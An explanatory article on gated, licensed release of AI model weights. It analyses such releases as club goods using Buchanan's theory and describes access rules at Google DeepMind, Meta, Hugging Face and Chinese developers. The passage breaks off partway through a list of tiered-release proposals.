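# Gated release of AI model weights under licence: the club-good model, access rules and their limits

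## What is a gated release of model weights?

In a gated release, the developer of an artificial intelligence model gives copies of the model's weights, under a licence, only to parties that it has approved or that have accepted stated terms. This approach lies between two better-known practices. Some firms keep the weights on their own servers and offer only the use of the model, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others put the weights on a public website for anyone to download, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Economists would call weights released under a gate a club good, because one member's copy leaves no less for the rest and the owner can refuse non-members.

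Weights are the numbers that training produces. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), compares a model's source code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the building. The code specifies which calculations the computer performs, using weights that hold what the model has learned. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the result is a set of files that anyone can copy. The weights of Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *27th July 2026*, 2026), which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

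### What the holder gains and the developer gives up

Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the consequences. A hospital or bank can process confidential records on its own machines without sending them to a third party. A holder can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and this can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A holder can also quantize the model, which means storing the weights as less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or pass the files on to others.

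The need for computing power limits who can run model weights on their own machines. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, calls Kimi K3 impractical to run locally because of its size. But people without the hardware can rent it and use the weights on a cloud service.

Hosted access means using a model on the developer's or a cloud firm's servers, without receiving the weights. Whoever runs the server can log requests, block users or replace the model with a corrected version for everyone. A developer that hands over the weights gives up these controls. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the holder may run the model on a private computer, a general cloud service or a platform that specialises in hosting models, and that by default the developer sees none of this use. Among the hosting companies, only the operators of specialised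 platforms know which model they are running, so they are the only ones with whom a developer might arrange some monitoring.

The developer also cannot take the weights back. Bengio and colleagues describe public release as irreversible because deleting a website's copy stops many casual misusers but not a determined person, who will find another copy that someone stored or re-posted. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make holders adopt it.

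Both works discuss weights that anyone can download. With a gated release, the developer is better off in one respect, because it knows who it gave copies to and has a licence it can invoke against them. But recipients have the same files they would get from an open release, and those files keep working after the developer objects. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls the gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because approved users can share a screen, lend a password or send the weights to someone else. Solaiman still considers it a useful guardrail because it makes sharing harder.

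### The range from fully closed to fully open

Solaiman's paper describes release as a gradient with six levels, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. The table uses the seven-level scale and its examples, except in the last row, where the example is Solaiman's.

| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
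| Hosted, through an application | Use the model in the developer's own product | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted, through an API (a connection for other software) | Build the model into their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights for download | Run and alter the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
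| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and rebuild the model within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | Study, rebuild and use the model freely | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and code. Researchers do not agree on how to classify the most open models. Solaiman put BLOOM among the fully open systems, while Bengio and colleagues put it a step lower because its licence restricts use.

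The table has no row for gating because Solaiman treats it as a separate choice, which a developer can add to hosted access, an API or a download. Only a fully open release rules it out. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) accordingly uses "open-source" only for fully open models and ungated downloads. Kapoor and colleagues instead count a model as open when its weights are widely available, even if the developer restricts who may use it (by age, for instance). They add that such restrictions are hard to verify. A model behind a registration form may therefore be classed as open in one paper and gated in another.

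### Vetted release, click-through gate and conditional licence

In a vetted release, a person or a set procedure decides whether each applicant may download the weights. Google DeepMind currently releases *AlphaFold 3*, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, this way. Applicants name the non-commercial organisation they belong to, and Google decides at its "sole discretion", aiming to reply within two to three business days. Rejected applicants can still use the published code that runs the model, as well as a hosted version for non-commercial work, though the hosted version handles a narrower set of ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) and chemical modifications. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, writing from the Harbin Institute of Technology, asked Meta to reopen a rejected request for SAM 3 or SAM 3.1, models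 that pick out objects in images.

A click-through gate is a form with an "accept" button that gives access automatically, so it keeps out only people who will not give their details or accept the terms. Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish their models, uses this kind of gate by default for gated collections. According to its *Hub documentation*, any user who agrees to share contact details gets access, unless the developer switches to manual review. To get Meta's Llama 2, according to Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face*, an applicant opens the licence, reads it, fills in some details, ticks a box and submits the form. An approval email is due within one working day.

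An applicant cannot always tell a click-through gate from a vetted release. On Hugging Face's demonstration page, *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, visitors are asked to accept a licence and told that applicants must hold a certain research certificate. A setting that visitors cannot see determines whether anybody checks the certificate. In a forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user reported that requests for several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models had gone unanswered. Another user was surprised that approval was not automatic and suggested looking for ungated copies uploaded by third parties.

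Under a conditional licence, by contrast, anyone can download the weights without review, but some users, usually large firms, must obtain a separate agreement before they use the model in certain ways. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires this above 700 million monthly users, as Nobel and colleagues explain. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 uses a revenue threshold, which applies only to firms that sell access to models. The developer decides whether to give permission only when a firm passes the threshold or wants to start selling, and the firm itself has to notice that the condition applies. A firm that Moonshot refuses already has the weights but lacks permission for the restricted use. A conditional licence alone is therefore not a gated release, because it restricts use but not downloading. Developers can combine the two, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 when it required users to submit a request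 form before downloading the files and included the 700-million-user condition in the licence.

### A short history of release practice

Researchers routinely published model weights before anyone had much reason to withhold them. RedMonk traces the practice to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and notes that OpenAI still followed it with GPT-1 in June 2018.

The break came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model and publish a much smaller one because of concerns about "malicious applications". This began a staged release, in which everybody eventually gets the weights and the developer controls only the timing. OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters (another word for weights)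 in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

The staged release also included a small vetted one. By August, OpenAI had given four research organisations access to the full model so they could study it before publication. They included Cornell University and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI had also drafted a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models between organisations, and it published the text for others to reuse. It also reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Withholding weights achieves little once others can train an equivalent model, which in this case took about half a year.

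Meta then vetted applicants on a larger scale. In May 2022 it let anyone download the smaller models of a new family, up to 30 billion parameters, but limited the largest, with 175 billion, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence (Meta, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, 2022). By late July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access, and Meta had admitted 668 entities in 49 countries after screening each request by hand (Meta, 2022). That is about one in seven, but Meta was working through a priority list, so the rest had not necessarily been refused.

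In February 2023, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) also promised access to the first LLaMA model "on a case-by-case basis". *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the weights were on the forum 4chan a week later. Meta used the form and tick-box described above for Llama 2, later that year.

Chinese developers were loosening their terms over the same period. Huxiu's article *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026) gives two examples. Zhipu limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research, then asked companies to register, and from GLM-4.5 onwards used the standard open-source MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Alibaba required services with more than 100 million monthly users to apply to use its first Qwen model in 2023, and later moved many models to the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

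In 2026 several of these firms returned to custom licences. MiniMax released M2.7 in April with a ban on commercial use without written permission, which drew complaints. Two months later, its licence for M3 required a separate agreement only for products with annual revenue above 20 million dollars. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had asked very large users only to display the model's name, but its K3 licence added a requirement for a separate agreement. Alibaba placed a condition on its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, and left the 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, however, both came out under the MIT licence in August 2026.

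In RedMonk's September 2026 count, 51% of the 96 models the firm tracks were open "in some fashion" and the rest were closed. The count covers only one firm's list, and the terms of the open models vary widely. Anyone may sell DeepSeek's models, for example, while a large cloud company needs permission to sell Kimi K3. Developers also switch between open and closed releases. OpenAI opened GPT-2, closed GPT-3 and opened gpt-oss, and Meta followed the downloadable Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark.

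### Limiting misuse and earning revenue

Nobel and colleagues write that developers hold weights back to curb misuse or to keep a competitive edge. It is often hard to tell which reason applies. Meta said it restricted both OPT-175B and LLaMA "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but the non-commercial licence it chose for that purpose would also have stopped a rival from building a product on the model. RedMonk interprets the wider move to closed models as at least partly a way to create scarcity that vendors could profit from.

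A developer's motive for restricting its weights determines whom its rules must cover. A developer worried about misuse has to check everyone before they download the weights, because the dangerous recipient may be a single person with no revenue, and admitting one such person can be enough to cause harm. A developer that wants revenue can ignore almost everyone and wait for the few firms worth charging. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 fit the revenue motive. Huxiu notes that they exempt a company's internal use, and someone who wants to strip out the model's safeguards can download it like anyone else.

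Some restrictions serve neither purpose. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 excludes users in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. According to Huxiu, a MiniMax representative said the American exclusion was due to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios, and the company attributed the others to unsettled regulation. Organisations there can still apply for permission if they promise suitable compliance measures.

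The conditional licences have so far brought in little confirmed revenue. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of model output, had revenue of about 7.7 million dollars in 2025, well under the thresholds for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. In August, Moonshot was reportedly in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. DeepSeek sought more revenue from its own hosted service and left its licence unchanged. On the day it published new V4-Pro weights for anyone to use, it announced that it would raise the service's peak price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments in which such services measure text).

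## Why call gated weights a club good, and how well does the label fit?

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if the owner can stop people from using it at a reasonable cost. Gated weights are excludable and non-rival, which makes them a club good by the usual textbook definition. The theory behind the label is harder to apply because it assumes that members crowd each other and run the club themselves, and neither is obviously true of people who download a model.

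### The two-by-two table of goods

Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954) distinguished private goods from "collective consumption goods", which many people consume at once. *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) credits the paper with launching a large body of later work. Richard Musgrave did much to add exclusion to the standard definition. Classifying goods by whether many people can consume them at once and whether people can be excluded from them gives four types. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) arrange these types in a table that goes back to Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. The version below keeps some of their everyday examples and adds cases from AI.

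| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private goods: food, clothing; an hour on a rented AI chip | Common-pool resources: fish stocks, groundwater; a free demonstration server with no login |
| Non-rival | Club goods: streaming services, toll roads; gated weights | Public goods: street lighting, knowledge; open weights |

Open weights are a public good because each download leaves the files intact for everyone else and the developer cannot stop anyone from downloading them. The only difference with gated weights is that the developer can refuse people for a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which sorts data and AI assets by the same two properties, lists trained weights as "excludable until leaked". Stinckwich and colleagues stress that both properties vary by degree. For instance, a click-through gate excludes hardly anyone, while a vetted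 release can exclude most applicants.

Hosted access is harder to classify. The weights on the server are non-rival, but every answer takes chip time that another customer could have used. The service therefore behaves like a club good when the servers have spare capacity and more like a private good at busy hours, when the operator may charge extra, as DeepSeek announced it would. Release under a conditional licence is also a mixed case, because the files are a public good and only the permission to use them in certain ways is excludable.

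Economists define club goods in different ways. *James Buchanan* (Marciano 2021), a history of the idea, describes them as non-rival and excludable. *On Membership in Clubs*, by Fraser and Hollander, defines them as shared, excludable facilities "prone to congestion". A pay-per-view broadcast meets the first definition but not the second, because an extra viewer does not make the picture worse for the others. Gated weights meet the second, stricter definition only if each new member leaves the others worse off.

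### Buchanan's membership problem

Congestion was central to James Buchanan's "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), which dealt with goods between the purely private and the purely public. A swimming pool is the standard example. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to Buchanan's work, explains that more members lower the cost per member, and that each pool size has a best number of members and each number of members has a best pool size. Buchanan solved for the best membership and pool size together.

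A simplified version holds the size of the pool fixed. Suppose that *n* members split a fixed cost *F* equally, and that each of them suffers a crowding cost of *k* for every person in the club. Each member then bears:

*F*/*n* + *kn*

As the club grows, each member's share of the fixed cost falls and the crowding cost rises. The total is lowest when the saving from one more member equals the extra crowding, which happens when *F*/*n*² = *k*, or:

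*n* = √(*F*/*k*)

Suppose *F* is $100 million, roughly what GPT-4 cost to train according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Suppose also that *k* is $10,000, a figure with no source. The best size is then 100 members.

| Members | Share of fixed cost | Crowding cost | Total per member | Total if *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
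| 50 | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 200 | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

A 101st member would save each existing member about $9,900 but cost each $10,000, so they would vote against admitting anyone else. Because of the square root, the best size changes proportionally less than the costs do. It would rise only to about 316 members if training cost ten times as much, and to 1,000 if crowding cost a hundredth as much. If there were no crowding cost (*k* = 0), every newcomer would lower everyone's bill, so no finite size would be best and the model would give no reason to limit membership.

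The comparison with a swimming pool partly fails because spending more on training doesn't relieve crowding, whereas a bigger pool gives each swimmer more room. More spending may produce a better model, but a larger model needs more computing power from each user.

Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler's *The Theory of Externalities, Public Goods, and Club Goods* adds the condition that members should pay for each use according to the congestion it causes for others, as drivers do on a road with higher tolls at rush hour. The operator of a hosted model can charge this way because it meters every request, but a developer that has handed over the weights usually cannot.

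### What crowding means for weights

Copies of a file do not congest. *Club Formation by Rational Sharing*, a study of file-sharing networks by Ng, Chiu and Lin, distinguishes bandwidth and storage, which do congest, from the shared information, which many people can use at once without degrading it. In the study's model, new members can improve the club because they bring files of their own. Weights can benefit in a similar way. NTIA notes that developers of open models gain from community improvements, such as ways to run a model more efficiently. If members of a gated release share such improvements, *k* could be negative and the club would have no reason to stop growing. The study also found that this effect is limited, because members have less reason to contribute once the club offers most of what they want.

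The computing power that runs the weights does get congested, but mostly outside the club. Each recipient of a gated release brings or rents its own machines. If demand for chips pushes up rents, everyone who rents them pays more, including people who run other models, so reducing one model's membership would barely help. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes AI models and computing power together as "rival in production, non-rival in inference" (running a trained model). That is misleading, because inference uses chips while it runs, and only the weights are non-rival.

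The gate can also become crowded. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, follows Elinor Ostrom and Charlotte Hess in arguing that shared information still takes scarce labour to document, host and defend. Vetting takes labour too. Meta, for example, screened each request for OPT-175B by hand. An automatic gate would remove this work, but it would also remove the reviewers' judgement.

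In a commercial release, competition is probably the main source of crowding. A firm that sells a service built on gated weights loses some of its advantage when a rival gets the same files. Unlike crowding in a pool, where nobody gains from the space a swimmer loses, competition that cuts the firm's profit may also lower prices for its customers. A club that limits its numbers to protect members' profits will therefore tend to be smaller than the public would want.

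Each new recipient also adds some risk of a leak or misuse. A leak hurts members by ending their exclusive access, so it belongs in the formula as part of *k*. Misuse mostly hurts people outside the club, so members who counted only their own costs would ignore that harm and might admit too many people. Buchanan's formula gives the club size that is best for society only when members bear all the costs and gains of admitting someone, but competition and misuse also affect outsiders.

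### Why exclusion is wasteful and developers still want it

If a model is harmless and another copy costs almost nothing, turning people away is wasteful. Buchanan argued more generally in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* (1968, Econlib) that once a pure public good exists, excluding anyone is inefficient because additional consumers cost nothing to serve. Suppose a developer charges $10,000 for access to its weights, and a small laboratory would gain $2,000 from using them. The laboratory won't buy access, so it misses out on the $2,000 gain, and excluding it saves the developer almost nothing.

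A developer that charged only the cost of another copy would charge close to zero and never recover the cost of training. NTIA compares AI models to books and television shows, which also cost a lot to create and little to reproduce. It also raises the possibility that reliance on open models could weaken the incentive for expensive research. Excluding users can therefore be wasteful once a model exists, even though the prospect of excluding them may have been part of the reason somebody paid to train it.

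Marciano explains that Buchanan's solution was to charge each person what a shared good was worth to them. The laboratory would then pay up to $2,000, a large bank might pay $2 million, and the developer would exclude neither. Samuelson objected that people would understate their interest in order to pay less. A gate solves only part of this problem, because it keeps the files from people who pay nothing, but an applicant can still understate how much it values them. Developers instead rely on things they can check more easily, such as an organisation's revenue or whether it is commercial. A licence that is free below a revenue threshold and charges large firms is a rough version of Buchanan's individual prices.

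Developers can also give the weights away and sell something else. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses Alibaba as its main example. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its cloud service charges customers for dedicated deployment of the same model. IBM does something similar with its Granite models. But someone who downloads the weights and runs them independently doesn't need to buy the service.

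Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia, which launched an alliance in favour of open models in July 2026, sells chips and can profit from a model no matter who developed it. A firm that mainly sells access to its own model has more to lose from open weights.

### One owner in place of a membership

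Buchanan was describing a "cost and consumption sharing arrangement" as well as a type of good. In this arrangement, a group pays for something together and decides who may use it. Marciano traces the idea to Buchanan's dispute with Samuelson about who should pay for public goods. Samuelson divided the cost using a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by weighing different people's welfare against each other. Buchanan objected that whoever wrote the formula would impose their own values on everyone else. If people agreed among themselves on what each would pay, they would not need such a formula, and clubs were a way of reaching that agreement.

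Most gated releases work differently. The recipients of AlphaFold 3 didn't pay for its training or vote on its terms, and Google alone decides who gets access. They consent only in that they can accept or refuse the licence. Garrido-Merchán uses one of Ostrom's principles to distinguish a commons, where most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, from a firm, where the owner sets them. By that test, a developer's gated release is more like a firm, however many people it admits.

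"Club good" can still be the right term, since economists have also applied club theory to clubs with a single owner. Fraser and Hollander, for example, cover clubs that maximise profit. But ownership can change the best number of members. Suppose everyone in the earlier example values access at $3 million before crowding. A club run by its members admits 100 and leaves each $1 million better off. Now suppose a single owner has already paid for training and can charge each member the full value of access after crowding. The owner's revenue is *n* × ($3 million − $10,000 × *n*), which is highest with 150 members paying $1.5 million each. The owner admits 50 more members than the member-run club and makes a profit of $125 million after training costs, while the members gain nothing.

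A toll road is a closer comparison than a swimming club, because one owner sets the charge and drivers have no say in it. Some economists use "toll good" as another name for a club good. The comparison fits only releases that carry a fee. Meta did not charge the researchers it admitted to OPT-175B, so in Buchanan's model it paid all of *F* itself. That kind of gate works more like a permit, because users have no cost to divide among themselves.

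### The proposed open-model consortium

A 2026 proposal comes much closer to what Buchanan described. *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that companies will eventually pool money to train models that they all use. It argues that the cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions, and that companies able to earn money from their best models will stop giving them away. Businesses that rely on open models would then need another source. The essay suggests that many would pay a tenth of the cost of a leading model, or a fiftieth if the consortium worked well. For a $1 billion model, that would be $100 million or $20 million.

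In return for sharing the cost, members would get a say in development, such as what sizes of model to train, or early access so that they could build their own tools. Buchanan's clubs also combine shared costs with some control by members. But the finished model would be open to outsiders too, so the weights would be a club good only until their release.

This gives each company a reason to let others pay. According to Marciano, Buchanan thought the outcome depended on the group's size. People in a small group respond to each other and may cooperate, but in a large group each person assumes their own contribution will not affect what others do, so contributes nothing. Ten companies could probably watch and bargain with one another, but fifty would find it harder.

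According to the essay, such a project would probably fail, because a team training a model has to concentrate on its own needs rather than try to serve every possible user. A reader commented that members would race to add private improvements to the shared model, leaving it as little more than a starting point. Another pointed to unsettled questions about governance and pooling intellectual property.

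The closest existing example is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in March with eight inaugural members, including Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral and NVIDIA are to develop the first base model together. NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* describes the other members' contributions as data, evaluations and expertise in particular fields. The model trains on NVIDIA's cloud service, and the coalition plans to release it openly. Interconnects describes the coalition as an attempt to start a consortium inside a single wealthy company. Such a project may need one firm's money at first, since Ng and colleagues found that a sharing club can stay empty unless someone supplies content before the members arrive. Relying on that money also makes the project dependent on the firm. Interconnects lists several reasons why NVIDIA might withdraw,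 including that its models could compete too well with those of its biggest customers.

### Rival labels

Few authors apply the term "club good" to gated weights. Garrido-Merchán does so for a gated release, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the two properties of a club good for trained weights in its table but doesn't use the label. Most other uses of the term concern AI models in general or hosted services. The label therefore applies standard theory in a way that few people have worked out in detail, and researchers have proposed several other labels for AI models.

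In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call large language models quasi-public goods. Their main contribution is to treat excludability as something a firm chooses. In their model, a firm restricts access until the extra profit from doing so equals the value of the users, technology and reputation it would forgo. This fits the way developers have switched between open and closed releases, which would be puzzling if excludability were fixed by the technology. They apply the term "club good" to OpenAI's business strategy, which they characterise by premium services and high barriers to API access.

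They also rate five model families on a Public Goods Index, the average of three scores between 0 and 1.

| Model | Non-rivalry | Non-excludability | Net benefit to others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

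The measurements behind the index are weak. The non-rivalry score combines a model's capacity with the load on it, and the appendix marks the capacity score as "Assumed" for every model except Qwen. For Llama and Qwen, Zhang and Zhang measure load by downloads, so Qwen's 40 million downloads count as crowding even though one person's copy does not limit anyone else's use. This is why Qwen, which anyone can copy, scores as far more rival than Claude, which runs on servers with limited capacity. If Qwen's non-rivalry score were 1.00, its index would be 0.867 and it would rank first. Zhang and Zhang attribute Llama's first place to its benefits to others, but Qwen scores higher on that measure in their table.

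The index would also be of little use for comparing gates, because it has only three grades of licence (proprietary, restricted and open). A vetted release for researchers could fall into the same middle grade as Llama. Zhang and Zhang also conclude that firms restrict access more than is good for society. But their model leaves out the main safety argument for a gate, because in their equations openness increases the benefits to others without directly increasing the harms.

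In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "impure public goods", and cite Gries and Naudé (2022) for "club goods" as an alternative. They argue that weights are useless without computing power, energy and engineering skill, which only some people can afford, so even openly released models are out of most people's reach. This barrier does not depend on licences. They compare it to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything. The books are still public goods, but access to their contents has become "club-like".

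The library analogy describes the practical barrier well, and it also applies to gated weights, since an approved applicant still needs computing power. But a good is not excludable in the usual sense just because people must supply something else to use it. A free television broadcast is useless without a television set, yet economists use it as an example of a public good because the broadcaster cannot choose who watches. Likewise, DeepSeek cannot choose who runs its open weights. A developer that gates its weights can choose, at least when it hands out the files, and calling both cases club goods would hide that difference.

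"Digital public good" is a certification standard more than an economic category. The UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software, data, content and AI systems against nine indicators. Among other requirements, candidates must use an approved open licence, support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, respect privacy and avoid harm by design. Open weights could therefore meet Samuelson's definition of a public good and still fail certification. The alliance's registry held 241 certified items at the start of 2026, but a foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues says that no AI system had yet received formal recognition.

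Gated weights would have little chance of qualifying as a digital public good. An expert group convened by the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF recommended against accepting even Responsible AI Licences, such as BLOOM's, which allow public downloads but forbid certain uses. It considered them too hard to enforce and unsuited to preventing harm. The group was more willing to accept gated training data, and developers who cannot publish all their data could instead explain how to get gated access to it.

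## How do developers decide who gets the weights?

To run a gated release, a developer has to take applications, decide on them, deliver the files and record who received them. It can check some of what applicants say about who they are, but it usually has to trust what they say about their plans.

### From application to download: AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind asks for the applicant's name, country of residence, work email address and Google account on its AlphaFold 3 request form. Applicants also name their organisation and link to its public website. If it has no website, they can link to a LinkedIn page or an official company listing, since the link only has to confirm that the organisation exists.

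That link doesn't show that the applicant works there, but the email address offers some evidence. Boston University tells its researchers that the download link arrives at the first address on the form, the organisational one. An impostor would therefore need access to a mailbox at a real institution. Students and visitors often have such mailboxes, so an address shows a connection to a university but not a research post.

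Google checks less about what applicants plan to do. It admits people from non-commercial organisations, such as universities, research institutes, non-profits, news organisations and government bodies, who promise not to use the model for commercial work. The form has two pages of questions, and the second has only one, about whether the applicant intends to share the weights with colleagues, for example on a central computing cluster. No question covers the planned research, so a biologist designing a toxin could give the same answers as one designing a vaccine.

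Applicants also vouch for their own answers. Under Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, they warrant that the information they gave is correct and that they do not live in a country under US embargo. A false answer would break the contract, but the warranty doesn't help Google spot it. Applicants for AlphaFold 3 similarly confirm that they accept its terms, but nobody tests whether they have read them.

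Boston University reports that replies take a few hours to a few days. A decision made within hours probably involves little more than checking that the organisation is real and non-commercial. Successful applicants then download the weights from Google Drive, using the Google account they named.

Google puts an identifier unique to the form submission in each file. It may also keep the application and time-stamped download records for "an extended period" to investigate violations, even if the applicant deletes their Google account. The identifier and records could help Google trace the source of a leaked copy, but they don't prevent copying.

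Recipients may use the weights only if they got them directly from Google, though they may share them within their organisation under the terms. Universities handle this in different ways. The University of Hong Kong tells each user to request and download a personal copy. The University of York asks users of its computing cluster to fill in its own form, then automatically adds them to an AlphaFold group within 24 hours. York therefore partly decides who gets access, through something close to a click-through gate. If York's users share one copy and someone leaks it, the copy's identifier would lead Google to the university's application rather than to that person.

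### Gating on Hugging Face

Developers without their own application system can use Hugging Face's. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that a user logs in, opens the model's page in a browser and agrees to share a username and email address with the developer. The developer can add further questions. In Hugging Face's example, applicants give their company, select their country, choose between research, education and "other" as their purpose, and tick a box promising non-commercial use. The developer decides whether to check any of these answers.

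Hugging Face approves access requests automatically by default. If the developer switches to manual approval, each request goes onto a pending list until the developer accepts or rejects it. Developers can review these requests themselves or write a program that decides. They can also take applications on their own website, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2, and then pass the approved usernames to Hugging Face. Or they can approve only users who have paid.

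Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to whole organisations. This lets a developer judge each person separately, but the approval stays with the account when its owner changes jobs. A researcher approved because of a university post could move to a company and keep downloading the weights until somebody noticed.

A single approval can also cover more models than the applicant asked for. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* let an organisation put several models behind one gate, so anyone granted access to one model gets access to all of them, including any the organisation adds later. This saves work when the models carry similar risks, but someone vetted for a small model would also get a far more capable one if the developer added it to the collection.

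Approved users can download files in the browser or with a program, which has to send an access token (a string of characters that identifies the user's account, much like a password). Hugging Face can use the token to check that the account has permission, but not to tell who is using the token. Developers can also block users in the European Union, for instance if a licence forbids distribution there. Hugging Face works out a user's location from their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), so someone could get around the block by routing their connection through another country.

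The developer can download a list of every applicant's name, email address, request status, and times of application and review. The list shows who had permission to download the model, but not who downloaded it. Google's records for AlphaFold 3 also cover downloads.

Hugging Face gives developers three ways to withdraw access, which they can use at any time and without notice:

- Rejecting a user blocks them from the files and from applying again.
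- Cancelling an approval returns the request to the pending list.
- Resetting a request removes access, notifies the user by email and requires them to accept the terms and apply again.

A reset is the closest thing to a renewal. A developer could reset every user once a year, or whenever it changed the licence, but Hugging Face does not do this automatically.

All three methods control only what users can download from Hugging Face afterwards. A blocked user can't fetch a missing file or a newer version, and a program that downloads the weights each time it runs would stop working. Copies that users already had would keep working. Withdrawal is therefore most useful when the developer acts before a user downloads the weights or when users depend on updates.

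### Whom developers admit

Meta invited applications for OPT-175B and the first LLaMA from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Eligibility depended on doing research, so a company's scientists could qualify. Google's rule for AlphaFold 3 excludes companies and any academics working on their behalf.

The AlphaFold 3 rule is easier to apply, because a developer can check whether an employer is a company more easily than it can check what a scientist will do with a model. But the rule is a poor way to screen out dangerous users, since it excludes a drug company's safety team and admits any university researcher, whatever their intentions. It makes more sense as commercial protection. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that works on drug discovery, and the rule keeps the weights from that company's competitors.

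Other developers leave applicants to guess the criteria. On the discussion page for Meta's SAM 3.1, landrock0720 described a project to label images of industrial materials and asked Meta to reconsider a rejection (*Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*). The applicant gave "independent researcher" as an affiliation, but lacking an institution can't be the only ground for refusal, because hallowheart named a university and was also rejected. Another applicant, chris16482, the co-founder of an Australian company, was still waiting for a decision (*Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*). These posts are a small sample, and a one-sided one because people whom Meta admitted had no reason to post. Hugging Face lets developers attach a reason of up to 200 characters to a rejection, but both rejected applicants asked what they could add or correct, which suggests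 that they hadn't received one.

A developer can also approve a request through one channel and reject it through another. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reported that Meta had rejected their request on Hugging Face after they had got the model from Meta's own website. Another user replied that Meta's employees decide such requests by hand and had happened to decide differently this time. Whatever the cause, the rejection achieved nothing, because the user already had the weights. A developer with several distribution channels needs to apply the same decision in all of them.

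### Proposals for tiered release

Several proposals would make the strictness of the gate depend on how dangerous a model is. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, argue that developers should open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. They do not number their tiers, but they describe four outcomes:

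- Most models would remain open for anyone to download.
- If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had a clear scientific benefit, the developer would let only researchers with verified credentials download it.
- Other researchers could experiment with a risky model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use it without receiving the weights.
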